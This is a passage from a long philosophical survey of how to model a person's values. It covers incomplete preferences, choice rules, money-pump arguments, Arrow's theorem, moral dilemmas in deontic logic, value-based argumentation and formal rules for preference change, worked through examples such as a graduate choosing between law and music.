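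Chang's argument looks like the old one that removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang anticipates this objection and argues that her cases are not borderline ones. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that her defence misses another way the argument could commit the same fallacy, and that this would also explain why its main premise sounds so plausible. Parity is still possible after Elson's reply, but there is much less reason to believe in it.

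Chang argues for parity partly because she thinks people can justify a choice only between comparable options. If the careers are on a par, the graduate may still be able to choose one for a reason.

A set of utility functions can represent all these views except Chang's without any addition. For Regan, the functions are guesses at the truth; for Broome, they are ways of making a word precise; and for Raz, they are conflicting evaluations. But parity and incomparability both appear as disagreement between functions, so a modeller who believes in both has to add a label to distinguish them. For someone advising the graduate, the main practical difference is that only Regan's view implies there is always a correct ranking for her to look for.

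### Choosing without a full ranking

The graduate has to take a job even if she can't rank her options. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly when arguments from small changes reveal incompleteness, and concludes that these arguments need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that no other available option beats. Under this rule, the graduate may choose law or the better-paid music career, but not music at the old salary while the better offer is open.

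The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits an option only if at least one function in the set scores it at least as high as every other available option. The idea is that someone with an unresolved conflict should act on one of the acceptable ways of resolving it, but may choose which.

Sen's and Levi's rules can differ when one option is a compromise. Suppose the options, scored on the cautious and artistic functions, are law at (10, 5), music at the old salary at (6, 9), and a part-time legal job with some music teaching at (7, 6). Sen's rule permits the part-time job because neither law nor music beats it on both functions. Levi's rule forbids it because law is best on the cautious function and music is best on the artistic one. The part-time job isn't best on any weighted average of the two functions either, since it never scores more than 7, while law or music always scores at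 least 7.5.

Sen's rule therefore lets the graduate take a job that doesn't come first under any way of weighing her concerns. Levi's rule avoids this, but she can't apply it by comparing options two at a time. It permits the part-time job when either law or music is the only alternative, but not when both are available.

Levi's rule can also give different answers for the same preferences. Suppose a better compromise scores 8 on both functions. Neither function ranks it first, but it has the highest average score, 8 against 7.5 for each of the other options. Adding the average to the set of functions wouldn't change any of her preferences, because an option that scores higher on both functions also scores higher on their average. But Levi's rule would then permit the compromise, so a modeller has to decide whether to include the average.

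A weighted sum always produces a ranking. With equal weights, law and music both score 7.5 and improved music scores 8.5. But this implies that the graduate is indifferent at first and that $1,000 settles the choice, contrary to the small-improvement argument. The weights also mean nothing without a common scale. If we multiply the cautious scores by ten, which the theorem permits, law beats improved music by 52.5 to 40. Someone who can put the two functions on one scale and choose weights has already resolved most of the conflict.

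Hare (2010) showed that uncertainty makes a further difference. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the law offer and which contains the music offer, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left one. However the coin landed, the graduate doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. But the left envelope has the higher expected utility on both functions, so she should take it. Hare's rule is close to Levi's and permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing her preferences. Kaivanto (2016) refines this rule in *Ensemble Prospectism* to protect it from an argument that people who follow it can lose money through a series of choices.

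People often put off hard choices. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models someone who picks an option only if nothing beats it and it beats something else. Faced with law and improved music, this person would wait. If the old music offer were still open, she would take improved music, because it beats the old offer. That seems a poor reason to give up law, but her choice fits a known effect in which adding an inferior option makes a similar, better one more popular.

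### The money pump against incompleteness

Sen's rule can leave the graduate worse off when she makes more than one choice. Suppose she holds the improved music offer, at (7, 10). Someone offers to swap it for law, and she accepts, since neither is better. Then someone offers to swap law for music at the old salary, and she accepts again. Her job is now at (6, 9), worse on both functions than the one she started with.

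Gustafsson doesn't rely on this example. The person in it might keep law after the first swap, and if she knows about both swaps in advance, she has a reason to refuse the first. None of the possible results is better, in her view, than what she already has, and one is worse. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this sort of caution, and then designs a series of offers that exploits it.

Suppose the graduate has the music job, and $200 is too little to settle how it compares with law. She knows that a trader will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

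1. Keep music and pay $100.
2. Keep music and pay $200.
3. Swap music for law.
4. Swap music for law and pay $100.

If she refuses all four, she keeps music and pays nothing. To decide what to do, she works backwards:

- At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, because she can't rank music against law minus $100.
- At the third, refusing might leave her with law minus $100, and it can't get her anything she prefers to law. So she would accept.
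- At the second, she is in effect choosing between music minus $200 and law. She might take either.
- At the first, refusing might leave her with music minus $200, and it can't get her anything she prefers to music minus $100. So she accepts.

She has paid $100 to keep a job she could have kept for free. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He thinks this holds even though such a trader is unlikely to appear, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. So he counts preferences as always irrational if they would force her into irrationality in even one possible situation.

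He also answers the objection that nobody could rank every pair of options. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums, and a person needs only a method for ranking options when she compares them. This deals with the limits of memory, but it doesn't resolve the graduate's case, because she has compared her options and still has no ranking.

The argument assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on which options are still available, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as the weak point. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the money pump against incomplete preferences needs an assumption that is probably false. He suggests that people can protect themselves from it by never choosing an option worse than one they have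 already turned down.

With this policy, the graduate would not pay the trader. She would refuse the fourth offer if she reached it, because she would already have turned down law without the fee. She would refuse the second because she would already have turned down keeping music for $100. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to music or law without a fee, so she has no reason to pay. In the simpler series of swaps, she could exchange improved music for law but would not then accept the original music offer.

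Gustafsson objects that this treats a sunk cost as a reason, and that once the better job has gone, the graduate should consider only what she can still get. That is good advice for someone who would otherwise act against their present preferences, like a man who sits through a dull film because he paid for the ticket. But the graduate doesn't prefer the old music offer to law. Since her preferences permit either choice, she loses nothing by letting her earlier decisions settle it, and she avoids a worse result. Thornley's argument seems stronger.

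The policy she follows does matter. Suppose she keeps what she has unless somebody offers her something she prefers. If she held the old music offer, she would refuse to swap it for law, and so miss a later chance to swap law for the improved music offer.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which proposes a related rule, objects that someone who follows the rule settles on a plan at the start and then acts as if her preferences were complete. This is partly right, since an observer who saw only the graduate's later choices might think she had always preferred law. But her preferences may still be incomplete. Under Thornley's policy, once she has given up improved music for law, she must refuse worse music jobs, but if she were offered a music job better than the one she gave up, she could choose either that job or law.

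### When each value gives only an order

The models so far give every option a number. But a person may know only that one option is safer or more interesting than another, not by how much. She could then count each value as one vote and choose whichever option wins a majority.

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that preferences based on several criteria can run in circles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

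| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who goes by the majority of attributes will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen of the 62 students, or about 27%, had this circular preference, and none had the reverse. If those 17 had answered carelessly, with each direction equally likely, the chance of all of them choosing the same direction would have been one in 65,536. The other 45 gave transitive answers, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

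May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an informal experiment about imaginary spouses in which most people's preferences weren't circular. In a later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between potential partners, and transitive models explained their choices better overall than models that allow circular preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times to separate real preferences from noise, and attributes 19% of the circular choices in one dataset and 14% in another to truly circular preferences. So circular preferences do occur, but probably less often than raw choices suggest.

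Requiring more than a bare majority of dimensions doesn't rule out circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who prefers one option to another if it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve dimensions. With twelve options, this rule can still produce a circle.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He was writing about groups of people, but the mathematics is the same if the voters are one person's values. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two values, and each value ranks all the options. We want a rule that turns any such rankings into one complete and transitive ranking, and that meets these conditions:

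- If every value ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how each value ranks X against Y.
- No single value always gets its way, whatever the others favour.

Arrow proved that no rule can do this.

A points system shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Suppose each of May's candidates gets two points for coming first on an attribute, one for second and none for third. All three get three points. If C then turns out to be the least intelligent, plainest and poorest, A rises to five points and B to four. A is now ahead of B, although neither has changed. Someone might accept this if she treats C's scores as evidence of how large the differences between A and B are, but then she is using more information than the rankings alone provide.

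We could also drop the third condition and let one value always decide. Unlike rule by a human dictator, this wrongs nobody, and a student who ranks partners purely by intelligence isn't confused. But she would have to accept any loss of looks and wealth for the slightest gain in intelligence, and few people have a value that they would put first regardless of what they lost on the others.

The remaining approach is to drop the requirement for a complete ranking. A person can then rank one option above another only when at least one of her values favours it and none opposes it. This is the same rule as for the set of utility functions, applied to orders instead of numbers. If each value ranks all the options consistently, the resulting ranking is transitive and meets all three of Arrow's conditions.

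The rule is less safe if the values themselves have gaps. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose she prefers the first red ball to the second but can't rank the third against either, and has similar gaps for the other colours. Box 1 may then be better than box 2 on red, box 2 better than box 3 on green, and box 3 better than box 1 on blue, with neither box worse on the other colours in each comparison. If she prefers a box whenever it is better on one colour and not worse on the others, she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for this reason that such principles should require "at least as good" instead of "not worse". She would then leave the boxes unranked, and for the same reason she would leave May's three candidates unranked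 too.

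## Reasoning from values that contradict each other

During the Second World War, a French student asked Jean-Paul Sartre for advice. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French to avenge him and fight the Germans. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes him as torn between devotion to one person, which was sure to do some good, and a much larger cause in which he might achieve nothing.

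The student believes that he ought to stay and also that he ought to go. If we modelled him with a set of utility functions, as with the graduate choosing between law and music, we could conclude that he can't rank his options, but we would miss the conflict between his obligations. The graduate has no such conflict, because turning down the orchestra wrongs nobody. Values like the student's are easier to write as sentences about what someone ought to do. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, OA means that the person ought to do A.

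In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a modeller records that the student ought to stay, and also that it is not the case that he ought to stay. The first sentence implies that either he ought to stay or he ought to rob a bank. The second rules out the first option, so he ought to rob a bank. The same steps would prove that he ought to do anything at all. Anyone who wants to reason from the student's values therefore has to check whether they contradict each other and, if they do, prevent arbitrary conclusions from following.

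### From two duties to a contradiction

S stands for staying with his mother, J for joining the Free French, and O for "he ought to". OS and OJ do not contradict each other. The contradictory of OS is "it is not the case that he ought to stay", which is different from both "he ought to join" and "he ought not to stay". Deriving a contradiction requires adding principles about how duties behave, and there are two well-known ways to do this.

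One uses the joining principle, which philosophers call agglomeration. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both. It also uses the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. OS
2. OJ
3. He cannot do both S and J.
4. O(S and J), from 1 and 2 by the joining principle.
5. If O(S and J), then he can do both S and J, because "ought" implies "can".
6. Not O(S and J), from 3 and 5.

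Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The other argument doesn't join any duties. It uses an inheritance principle, that if someone ought to do A, and A makes B unavoidable, then she ought to do B. It adds that no act is both obligatory and forbidden:

1. OS
2. OJ
3. If he joins, he cannot stay.
4. O(not S), from 2 and 3 by inheritance.
5. Not O(not S), from 1, because no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

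Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the joining version, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the inheritance version is harder to resist because its principles seem more like truths about what "ought" means. The principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden follows from two claims that hardly anyone wants to give up: that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and that an act is permitted exactly when it isn't forbidden.

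Inheritance is more doubtful. If someone ought to help an injured traveller, which requires that there be one, inheritance seems to imply that there ought to be an injured traveller. Standard deontic logic also applies the principle only when doing A logically implies doing B. Joining the Free French does not logically imply leaving his mother, since she might have moved to England with him. The inheritance argument needs a stronger principle that covers practical obstacles as well.

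### Dropping the joining principle

Bernard Williams rejected the joining principle in 1965. He argued that someone in the student's position thinks he ought to do each of two things but doesn't think he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, replies that people need the joining principle for ordinary reasoning. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. Obviously he ought to perform alternative service, but we can't prove this without using the joining principle to combine his duties into a single duty both to fight or perform alternative service and not to fight.

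Beirlaen would keep the principle but apply it only when the person can fulfil both duties. Smith can fulfil both of his duties, so we may join them. Line 4 of the joining argument no longer follows, because the student can't fulfil both.

This works only if the modeller describes the conflict in the right way. Suppose she writes it down as "he ought to stay" and "he ought not to stay". Then even the restricted principle proves far too much:

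1. He ought to stay, so he ought to stay or steal, since staying would fulfil that too.
2. He ought not to stay.
3. He can fulfil both duties by leaving and stealing, so we may join them.
4. The only way to fulfil the joined duty is to steal, so he ought to steal.

Beirlaen avoids this by following Williams, who thought that real moral conflicts come from circumstances and never from logic alone. Agamemnon seems to have a duty to kill his daughter and a duty not to. Williams redescribes these as a commander's duty to further the expedition to Troy and a father's duty not to kill his child. Those duties conflict only because a goddess is delaying the fleet.

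If the student's duties are to stay and to join, and inheritance covers only logical consequences, the proof that he ought to steal fails. But this restriction also stops him from making the good inference that he ought to leave home, because he ought to join and joining means leaving home. Anyone who helped him plan would need to draw conclusions like that all the time.

### What makes principles consistent

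The philosopher Ruth Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. By this test the student's principles are consistent, because in a world without the war he could look after his mother and have no aggressor to fight. Williams mentions a man who thinks he ought never to take part in a blood sport but also that he ought to hunt foxes. His principles are inconsistent, because nobody could follow both in any world.

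This distinction is useful for anyone modelling values because it separates the fox hunter, who has made a mistake, from the student, who has reasonable principles and bad luck. But it doesn't block either of the arguments above, so Marcus still has to give up one of the principles they rely on. It also doesn't help the student decide what to do. Similarly, a defence lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and also tell the court if her client commits perjury, and it doesn't help her much to hear that the rules would be compatible if clients never lied.

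Marcus thought that people should also have a principle of avoiding such conflicts. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan explains that Marcus uses this principle to defend a moral code that contains dilemmas against the charge that it can't guide action. The principle is good advice for someone about to make a second promise that might clash with the first, but it doesn't help someone whose conflict began with an invasion.

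### Duties as defaults

Bas van Fraassen sketched a different approach in 1973, and Horty later connected it with logics that computer scientists had built for rules with exceptions. Such a rule, called a default, supports its conclusion unless something interferes. For example, we conclude that a bird can fly, but withdraw the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin. In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion.

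Suppose we treat each of the student's duties as a default, and he also ought to pay his rent. We then look for the largest sets of duties that he can fulfil together. There are two:

- stay, and pay the rent
- join, and pay the rent

We reason inside each set separately. The student can fulfil everything in a set, so no set contains a contradiction, and it never follows that he ought to rob a bank. Inside a set we can combine duties freely, so Smith still has a duty to perform alternative service. We can also use practical inferences, so in the set that includes joining, the student ought to leave home.

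Horty offers two policies for reaching an overall verdict from these sets. On the credulous policy, a person ought to do whatever at least one set supports. The student ought to stay, ought to join, and ought to pay his rent, though he has no duty to both stay and join. He may stay or join, but either way he will leave the other duty unfulfilled. On the sceptical policy, he ought to do only what every set supports, which is to pay his rent and to stay or join. If he pays his rent and stays, he has done everything required of him, but running away to Spain on his own would break the duty to stay or join.

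The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* explains that the credulous policy allows for moral conflicts. The sceptical policy removes them, and it seems right in many cases. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can save only one, hardly anyone would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. She has a duty to save one or the other. The credulous policy describes the student better, because he believes that he has both duties, but neither policy helps him decide.

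### Whether regret proves the conflict was real

Williams and Marcus thought that people's feelings afterwards show that some dilemmas are genuine. The student will rightly feel guilty about his mother if he joins the Free French, and about the war if he stays. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way, and both duties were real.

Opponents answer that saying the student should feel guilt already assumes that he has done wrong, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that he should feel bad, but he might appropriately feel regret, which doesn't involve believing that one has done wrong. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic, because he would otherwise die, will intensely regret the pain without thinking that she should have acted differently.

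Guilt may not require wrongdoing, either. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bill is driving carefully when a boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him but feels guilty anyway, and we would think it strange if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. If guilt makes sense for Bill, it could make sense for the student even if he chose correctly.

In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) counts a dilemma as genuine only if every option would be an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. He points out that the less we imply by calling an act wrong, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist.

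*Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* (Kahn, 2011) distinguishes duties that other considerations outweigh from duties that they cancel. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If the friend calls it off, the promise is cancelled and there is nothing to regret. If the woman misses lunch because she is taking an injured stranger to hospital, the promise is only outweighed, and she should apologise and arrange another day. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. In the lunch example, one possible explanation is that the friend still had a claim on her, which would make regret appropriate without making her choice wrong.

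So regret is weak evidence that the student does wrong whichever he chooses, but good evidence that the value he didn't act on still matters to him. A model that kept only the verdict "stay or join" couldn't explain why he would write to his mother every week from the front. Modellers who use the sceptical policy should therefore record the original duties alongside the verdict.

### Hal and Carla

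In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon works with arguments instead of duties, and treats an argument as only as strong as the value it promotes. One argument's attack on another fails if the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value. It succeeds if both promote the same value, or if their values haven't been ranked against each other.

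His example is a well-known puzzle about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without more. Carla has some at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. May he break in and take it? Here are four arguments, each attacking the one before it:

- **A (life):** Hal may take the insulin, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
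- **B (property):** Hal may not take it, because that would violate Carla's property rights.
- **C (property):** Hal must compensate Carla, and if he does, he has not violated her rights.
- **D (life):** Hal need not compensate her, because nobody should die for being poor.

If A and B are the only arguments, Hal may take the insulin when life ranks above property, because B's attack on A fails. If property ranks above life, B defeats A and he may not.

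With all four arguments, A and D stand under either ranking. D stands because nothing attacks it. If life ranks above property, D defeats C, which leaves B standing, but B is too weak to defeat A. If property ranks above life, D is too weak to defeat C, so C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A.

| Ranking | Attack that fails | Arguments left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Life over property | B on A | A, B and D |
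| Property over life | D on C | A, C and D |

Hal is allowed to take the insulin under either ranking, so people who rank the values differently can agree on that, though they still disagree about whether he has to pay. If he has no money, they no longer agree that he is allowed to take it. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that everyone must rank highest, so the fact that Hal can't pay defeats C under either ranking. For someone who puts property first, B then defeats A, and Hal is not allowed to take the insulin.

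Under "life over property", A and B both stand, even though B attacks A. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) states explicitly that a set of arguments can contain attacks and still be free of conflict, provided none of the attacks succeeds. So Carla's property right still stands after Hal has justifiably overridden it. This is what we would want if outweighed values keep some of their force.

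A ranking of values doesn't help when both sides appeal to the same value. Suppose someone objects that Hal would be putting Carla's life at risk. This argument also promotes life, so it defeats A on either ranking unless Carla has insulin to spare. If nobody knows whether she does, two factual arguments attack each other and neither outranks the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. The arguments for saving each child promote the same value, so ranking life above everything else doesn't help her choose between them.

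### Where the priorities come from

In Bench-Capon's system, the student's argument for staying promotes devotion to his mother, his argument for joining promotes resistance to an aggressor, and each attacks the other. If he ranks one value higher, he should make the choice that promotes it. If he ranks neither higher, both attacks succeed, and the system produces two acceptable sets of arguments, one for each choice, much as Horty's does.

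With these systems, a modeller can record everything the student believes he ought to do, contradictions included, without having to conclude that he ought to do something unrelated, such as rob a bank. But somebody has to supply the priority among values, which the student didn't have when he went to Sartre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Sartre used the case to express doubt that reasoning could answer such a question at all. Horty does let people reason about priorities, using further defaults about which considerations matter more. But those defaults can also conflict, and then they need priorities of their own.

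Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, call a ranking of values an "audience", because a speaker in a debate has to persuade listeners who rank values differently. This treatment is natural for modelling persuasion but less satisfactory for modelling one person, whose ranking is part of what we want to explain.

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives priorities more structure by letting them depend on context. It represents a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram with a general concept at the top, more specific concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each item can have a number for its importance, and a general concept's number is the average of the numbers directly beneath it.

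The main example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which people ask others in their social network for everyday help. For a community of single mothers, fairness means balanced give and take, so nobody keeps asking for help without offering any. This doesn't suit a second community, in which volunteers help older people who mostly ask for help and seldom offer it, so fairness there means sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. On a scale from −1 (opposition) to 1 (greatest importance), the second community rates balanced give and take at 0 and evenly shared work at 0.9. The mothers then decide that they like the newer idea too, and rate balanced give and take at 0.8 and evenly shared work at 0.7.

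Osman and d'Inverno score how well a community lives up to its values by multiplying its satisfaction of each property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. Suppose balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while evenly shared work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. This method treats conflict between the two ideas of fairness as a trade-off, in which sharing the work more evenly can make up for one-sided requests. As with a weighted sum of utility functions, somebody must first choose the weights.

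The model's users must also choose the properties, the language for stating them, the kind of average, and a way to measure how far behaviour satisfies each property. A group also needs a way to agree on its taxonomy. Mistakes at this stage can reverse the meaning of a value. The published formula for balanced give and take divides the help someone requests by the help she offers, and treats a higher ratio as better. A member who asked for ten favours and offered one would therefore score well on fairness. The ratio is presumably inverted, but there is no way to detect the error from within the formal model.

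The importance numbers come either from people or from a program that learns them from past behaviour. A longer account, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), reports that three hospital doctors agreed on an order for the four principles of medical ethics. They put justice first, then avoiding harm, then respect for patients' autonomy, and finally beneficence, which covers preventing harm and providing benefits. The model can store and use this order, but it contains no reason why justice should come first.

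It also can't predict how the order would change, because the importance of a value in a particular context is by definition independent of its importance in general. If the same doctors went to work in a refugee camp, they might well rank the principles differently, and their ranking at the hospital would imply nothing about the new one. Somebody would have to ask them again or add a rule that connects the two rankings.

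## Writing a rule for how values change

To predict how the hospital doctors would rank their principles in a refugee camp, we would need a rule for how their values change. Philosophers and computer scientists have written several such rules. Each requires the modeller to supply some facts about the person, and each keeps something about that person fixed while the rest changes.

### Which reasons move a person

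In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) model preferences as changing when different properties of the options start to matter to someone. After having gallstones, for example, a person may start choosing food for her health instead of its rich taste. She always knew which dishes were rich and which were healthy, but a different property now motivates her.

The model has two parts. One is the set M of properties that motivate the person at the moment, and this can change. The other is a weighing, which ranks sets of properties from better to worse and stays fixed. In state M, she finds x at least as good as y exactly when

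{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ is the weighing.

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), illustrate this with a student called Paris, who is choosing between three university programmes. Medicine has a great professor but not much mathematics. Physics has lots of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Suppose Paris's weighing puts both properties together first, then a great professor alone, then lots of mathematics alone, and finally neither. Her preferences then depend on what motivates her:

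| What motivates Paris | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Both properties | medicine ≻ physics ≻ biology |
| Only the professor | medicine ≻ physics ∼ biology |
| Only the mathematics | physics ≻ medicine ∼ biology |
| Neither | medicine ∼ physics ∼ biology |

If Paris stops caring who teaches her, she switches from medicine to physics without learning anything about either. She would switch back if she started caring again. Models in which only information changes explain such reversals less well, because people seldom unlearn what they know. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to motivate him once he is inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine.

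Dietrich and List derive the fixed weighing from two conditions. First, a person is indifferent between options that do not differ in any property that motivates her. Second, when a further property begins to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it stays the same. They also assume that for any two motivational states she could be in, she could be in one where only the properties common to both motivate her. Under this assumption, they prove that her preferences in all her states meet both conditions if and only if a single weighing generates them all.

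But this proof assumes that each motivational state goes with exactly one ranking. Suppose Paris dislikes mathematics. Her weighing puts a great professor alone first, then neither property, then both together, and mathematics alone last. When both properties motivate her, she ranks medicine first, biology second and physics last. When only mathematics does, medicine and biology tie and physics is still last. There is no state in which she prefers physics to medicine. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, she could become a keen mathematician only if her weighing changed, and the model has no rule for that. They see no principle of rationality that requires people to always weigh reasons the same way, and they think it would be bold to assume a psychological law that does.

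Dietrich and List mention a rival model by de Jongh and Liu, in which a person ranks properties by priority and, of two options, prefers the one with the highest-ranked property that they don't share. In this model, preferences change only when the ranking does. Paris could come to put mathematics first, but the modeller would need another rule to predict when.

It is also hard to observe which properties motivate someone. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste. On one occasion the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, so a model in which only cup colour motivates her predicts the same choice. He complains that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property motivating. They could define the motivating properties as the person's reasons, but then they couldn't use those properties to explain what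 a reason is.

Serving the coffee in a blue cup would settle that case, and Dietrich and List give a similar, more general reply. They leave it to psychology to find out what motivates people, but a modeller can add a guess about this and test the result. Even the weak guess that no more than three properties ever motivate someone at once implies that her ranking has at most eight levels, because there are only eight ways to have or lack three properties.

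The model may not describe changes in fundamental preferences at all. Dietrich and List concede that we could treat the weighing as a permanent preference among options as the person perceives them. Paris's preferences among programmes would then derive from this permanent preference, and only her perception of the programmes would change.

### Making one change fit with the others

Changing one preference often means changing others. Suppose Lane prefers Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie. If her other preferences stay the same, her preferences now form a circle.

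Sven Ove Hansson wrote a rule for such cases, which Till Grüne-Yanoff and he developed further. They adapted it from a theory of how people should revise their beliefs. The modeller supplies the change, and the rule works out what else has to move. As with the set of utility functions for the graduate choosing between law and music, a set of rankings represents the person, and she has a preference only if every ranking in the set contains it. There are four kinds of change:

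- Revision: she gains a preference.
- Contraction: she loses a preference.
- Addition: a new option becomes available.
- Subtraction: an option disappears.

The input preference alone does not determine the result, as Strohmaier and Messerli show with two films. Suppose someone has no view on how *Totoro* compares with *Bambi*. We represent her by two rankings. One contains only "*Totoro* is at least as good as *Bambi*", and the other contains only the reverse. She then comes to find *Totoro* at least as good. The ranking that favours *Totoro* can stay as it is, but we must add the new comparison to the one that favours *Bambi*. We can do this in two ways, both of which give her the input preference. If we keep the old comparison, that ranking makes the films equally good. If we delete it, *Totoro* is strictly better in both rankings, so she strictly prefers it.

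Hansson's solution is to change as little as possible. A simple way to measure change is to count the comparisons that someone gains or loses. In the ranking that favoured *Bambi*, keeping the old comparison makes one change and deleting it makes two, so we should keep it. But this may misrepresent her preferences. If she has just watched *Totoro* again and adored it, she probably strictly prefers it, but the modeller would have to supply that strict preference as the input to get that result.

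Lane could rank the Bee Gees first, then Bowie, then Britney, or Britney first, then the Bee Gees, then Bowie. Both rankings reverse two of her three old preferences, so counting reversals can't decide between them. Hansson therefore lets the modeller mark some options as "loosened", so that preferences about them change before others do. If a Bee Gees record prompted the change, Lane should move the Bee Gees to the top and leave Bowie ahead of Britney.

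Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for changing preferences conservatively. Changing them takes effort, and so did forming them, so a reader who spent months comparing two long biographies shouldn't casually discard the result. Long-term plans also depend on preferences that last. These are good reasons for a person not to change her preferences more than she needs to, but they are weak evidence that people follow the rule. A religious convert, for example, may overturn far more of her old preferences than consistency requires.

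The rule also doesn't represent how strongly someone prefers an option. It assumes that the change happens, so it can't explain why the same record would win over Lane but not her sister.

### Changing the strength of desires

Richard Bradley's rule, generalised conditioning, does deal with strength. It belongs to a version of decision theory in which people have a degree of belief and a degree of desire for each proposition, such as "I move to the country". Write P and V for someone's old probabilities and desirabilities, and Q and W for her new ones. The modeller chooses some propositions α₁, α₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and supplies her new attitudes to them. For any other proposition β, Strohmaier and Messerli give the rule as:

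Q(β) = Σ P(β | αᵢ) · Q(αᵢ)

W(β) = Σ [V(β | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] · Q(αᵢ | β)

The first equation averages the old probabilities of β given each αᵢ, weighted by the new probabilities of the αᵢ. In the second, V(β | αᵢ) is how much better or worse β would make things if αᵢ were true. Adding the new desirability of αᵢ to this gives the new desirability of β and αᵢ together, and the equation averages the result over the ways β could come true.

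Suppose a woman is wondering whether to move to the country. She expects to spend her weekends either hiking or in the city. She thinks these equally likely overall, but she is 80% confident that she would hike if she moved. Let zero stand for her prospects on average. Hiking weekends are worth −2 to her and city weekends 2. Moving would add 1 to hiking weekends, because the hills would be closer, and take 2 from city weekends, because the city would be further away. Moving is therefore worth

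0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (−2 + 2) = −0.8

which is below average, so she would rather stay. Then she comes to love the hills and tires of the city. Hiking weekends are now worth 2 and city weekends −2. If her beliefs haven't changed, moving is worth

0.8 × (1 + 2) + 0.2 × (−2 − 2) = 1.6

and she would rather go. The modeller put in a change of attitude to weekends, and the rule produced a change of attitude to moving.

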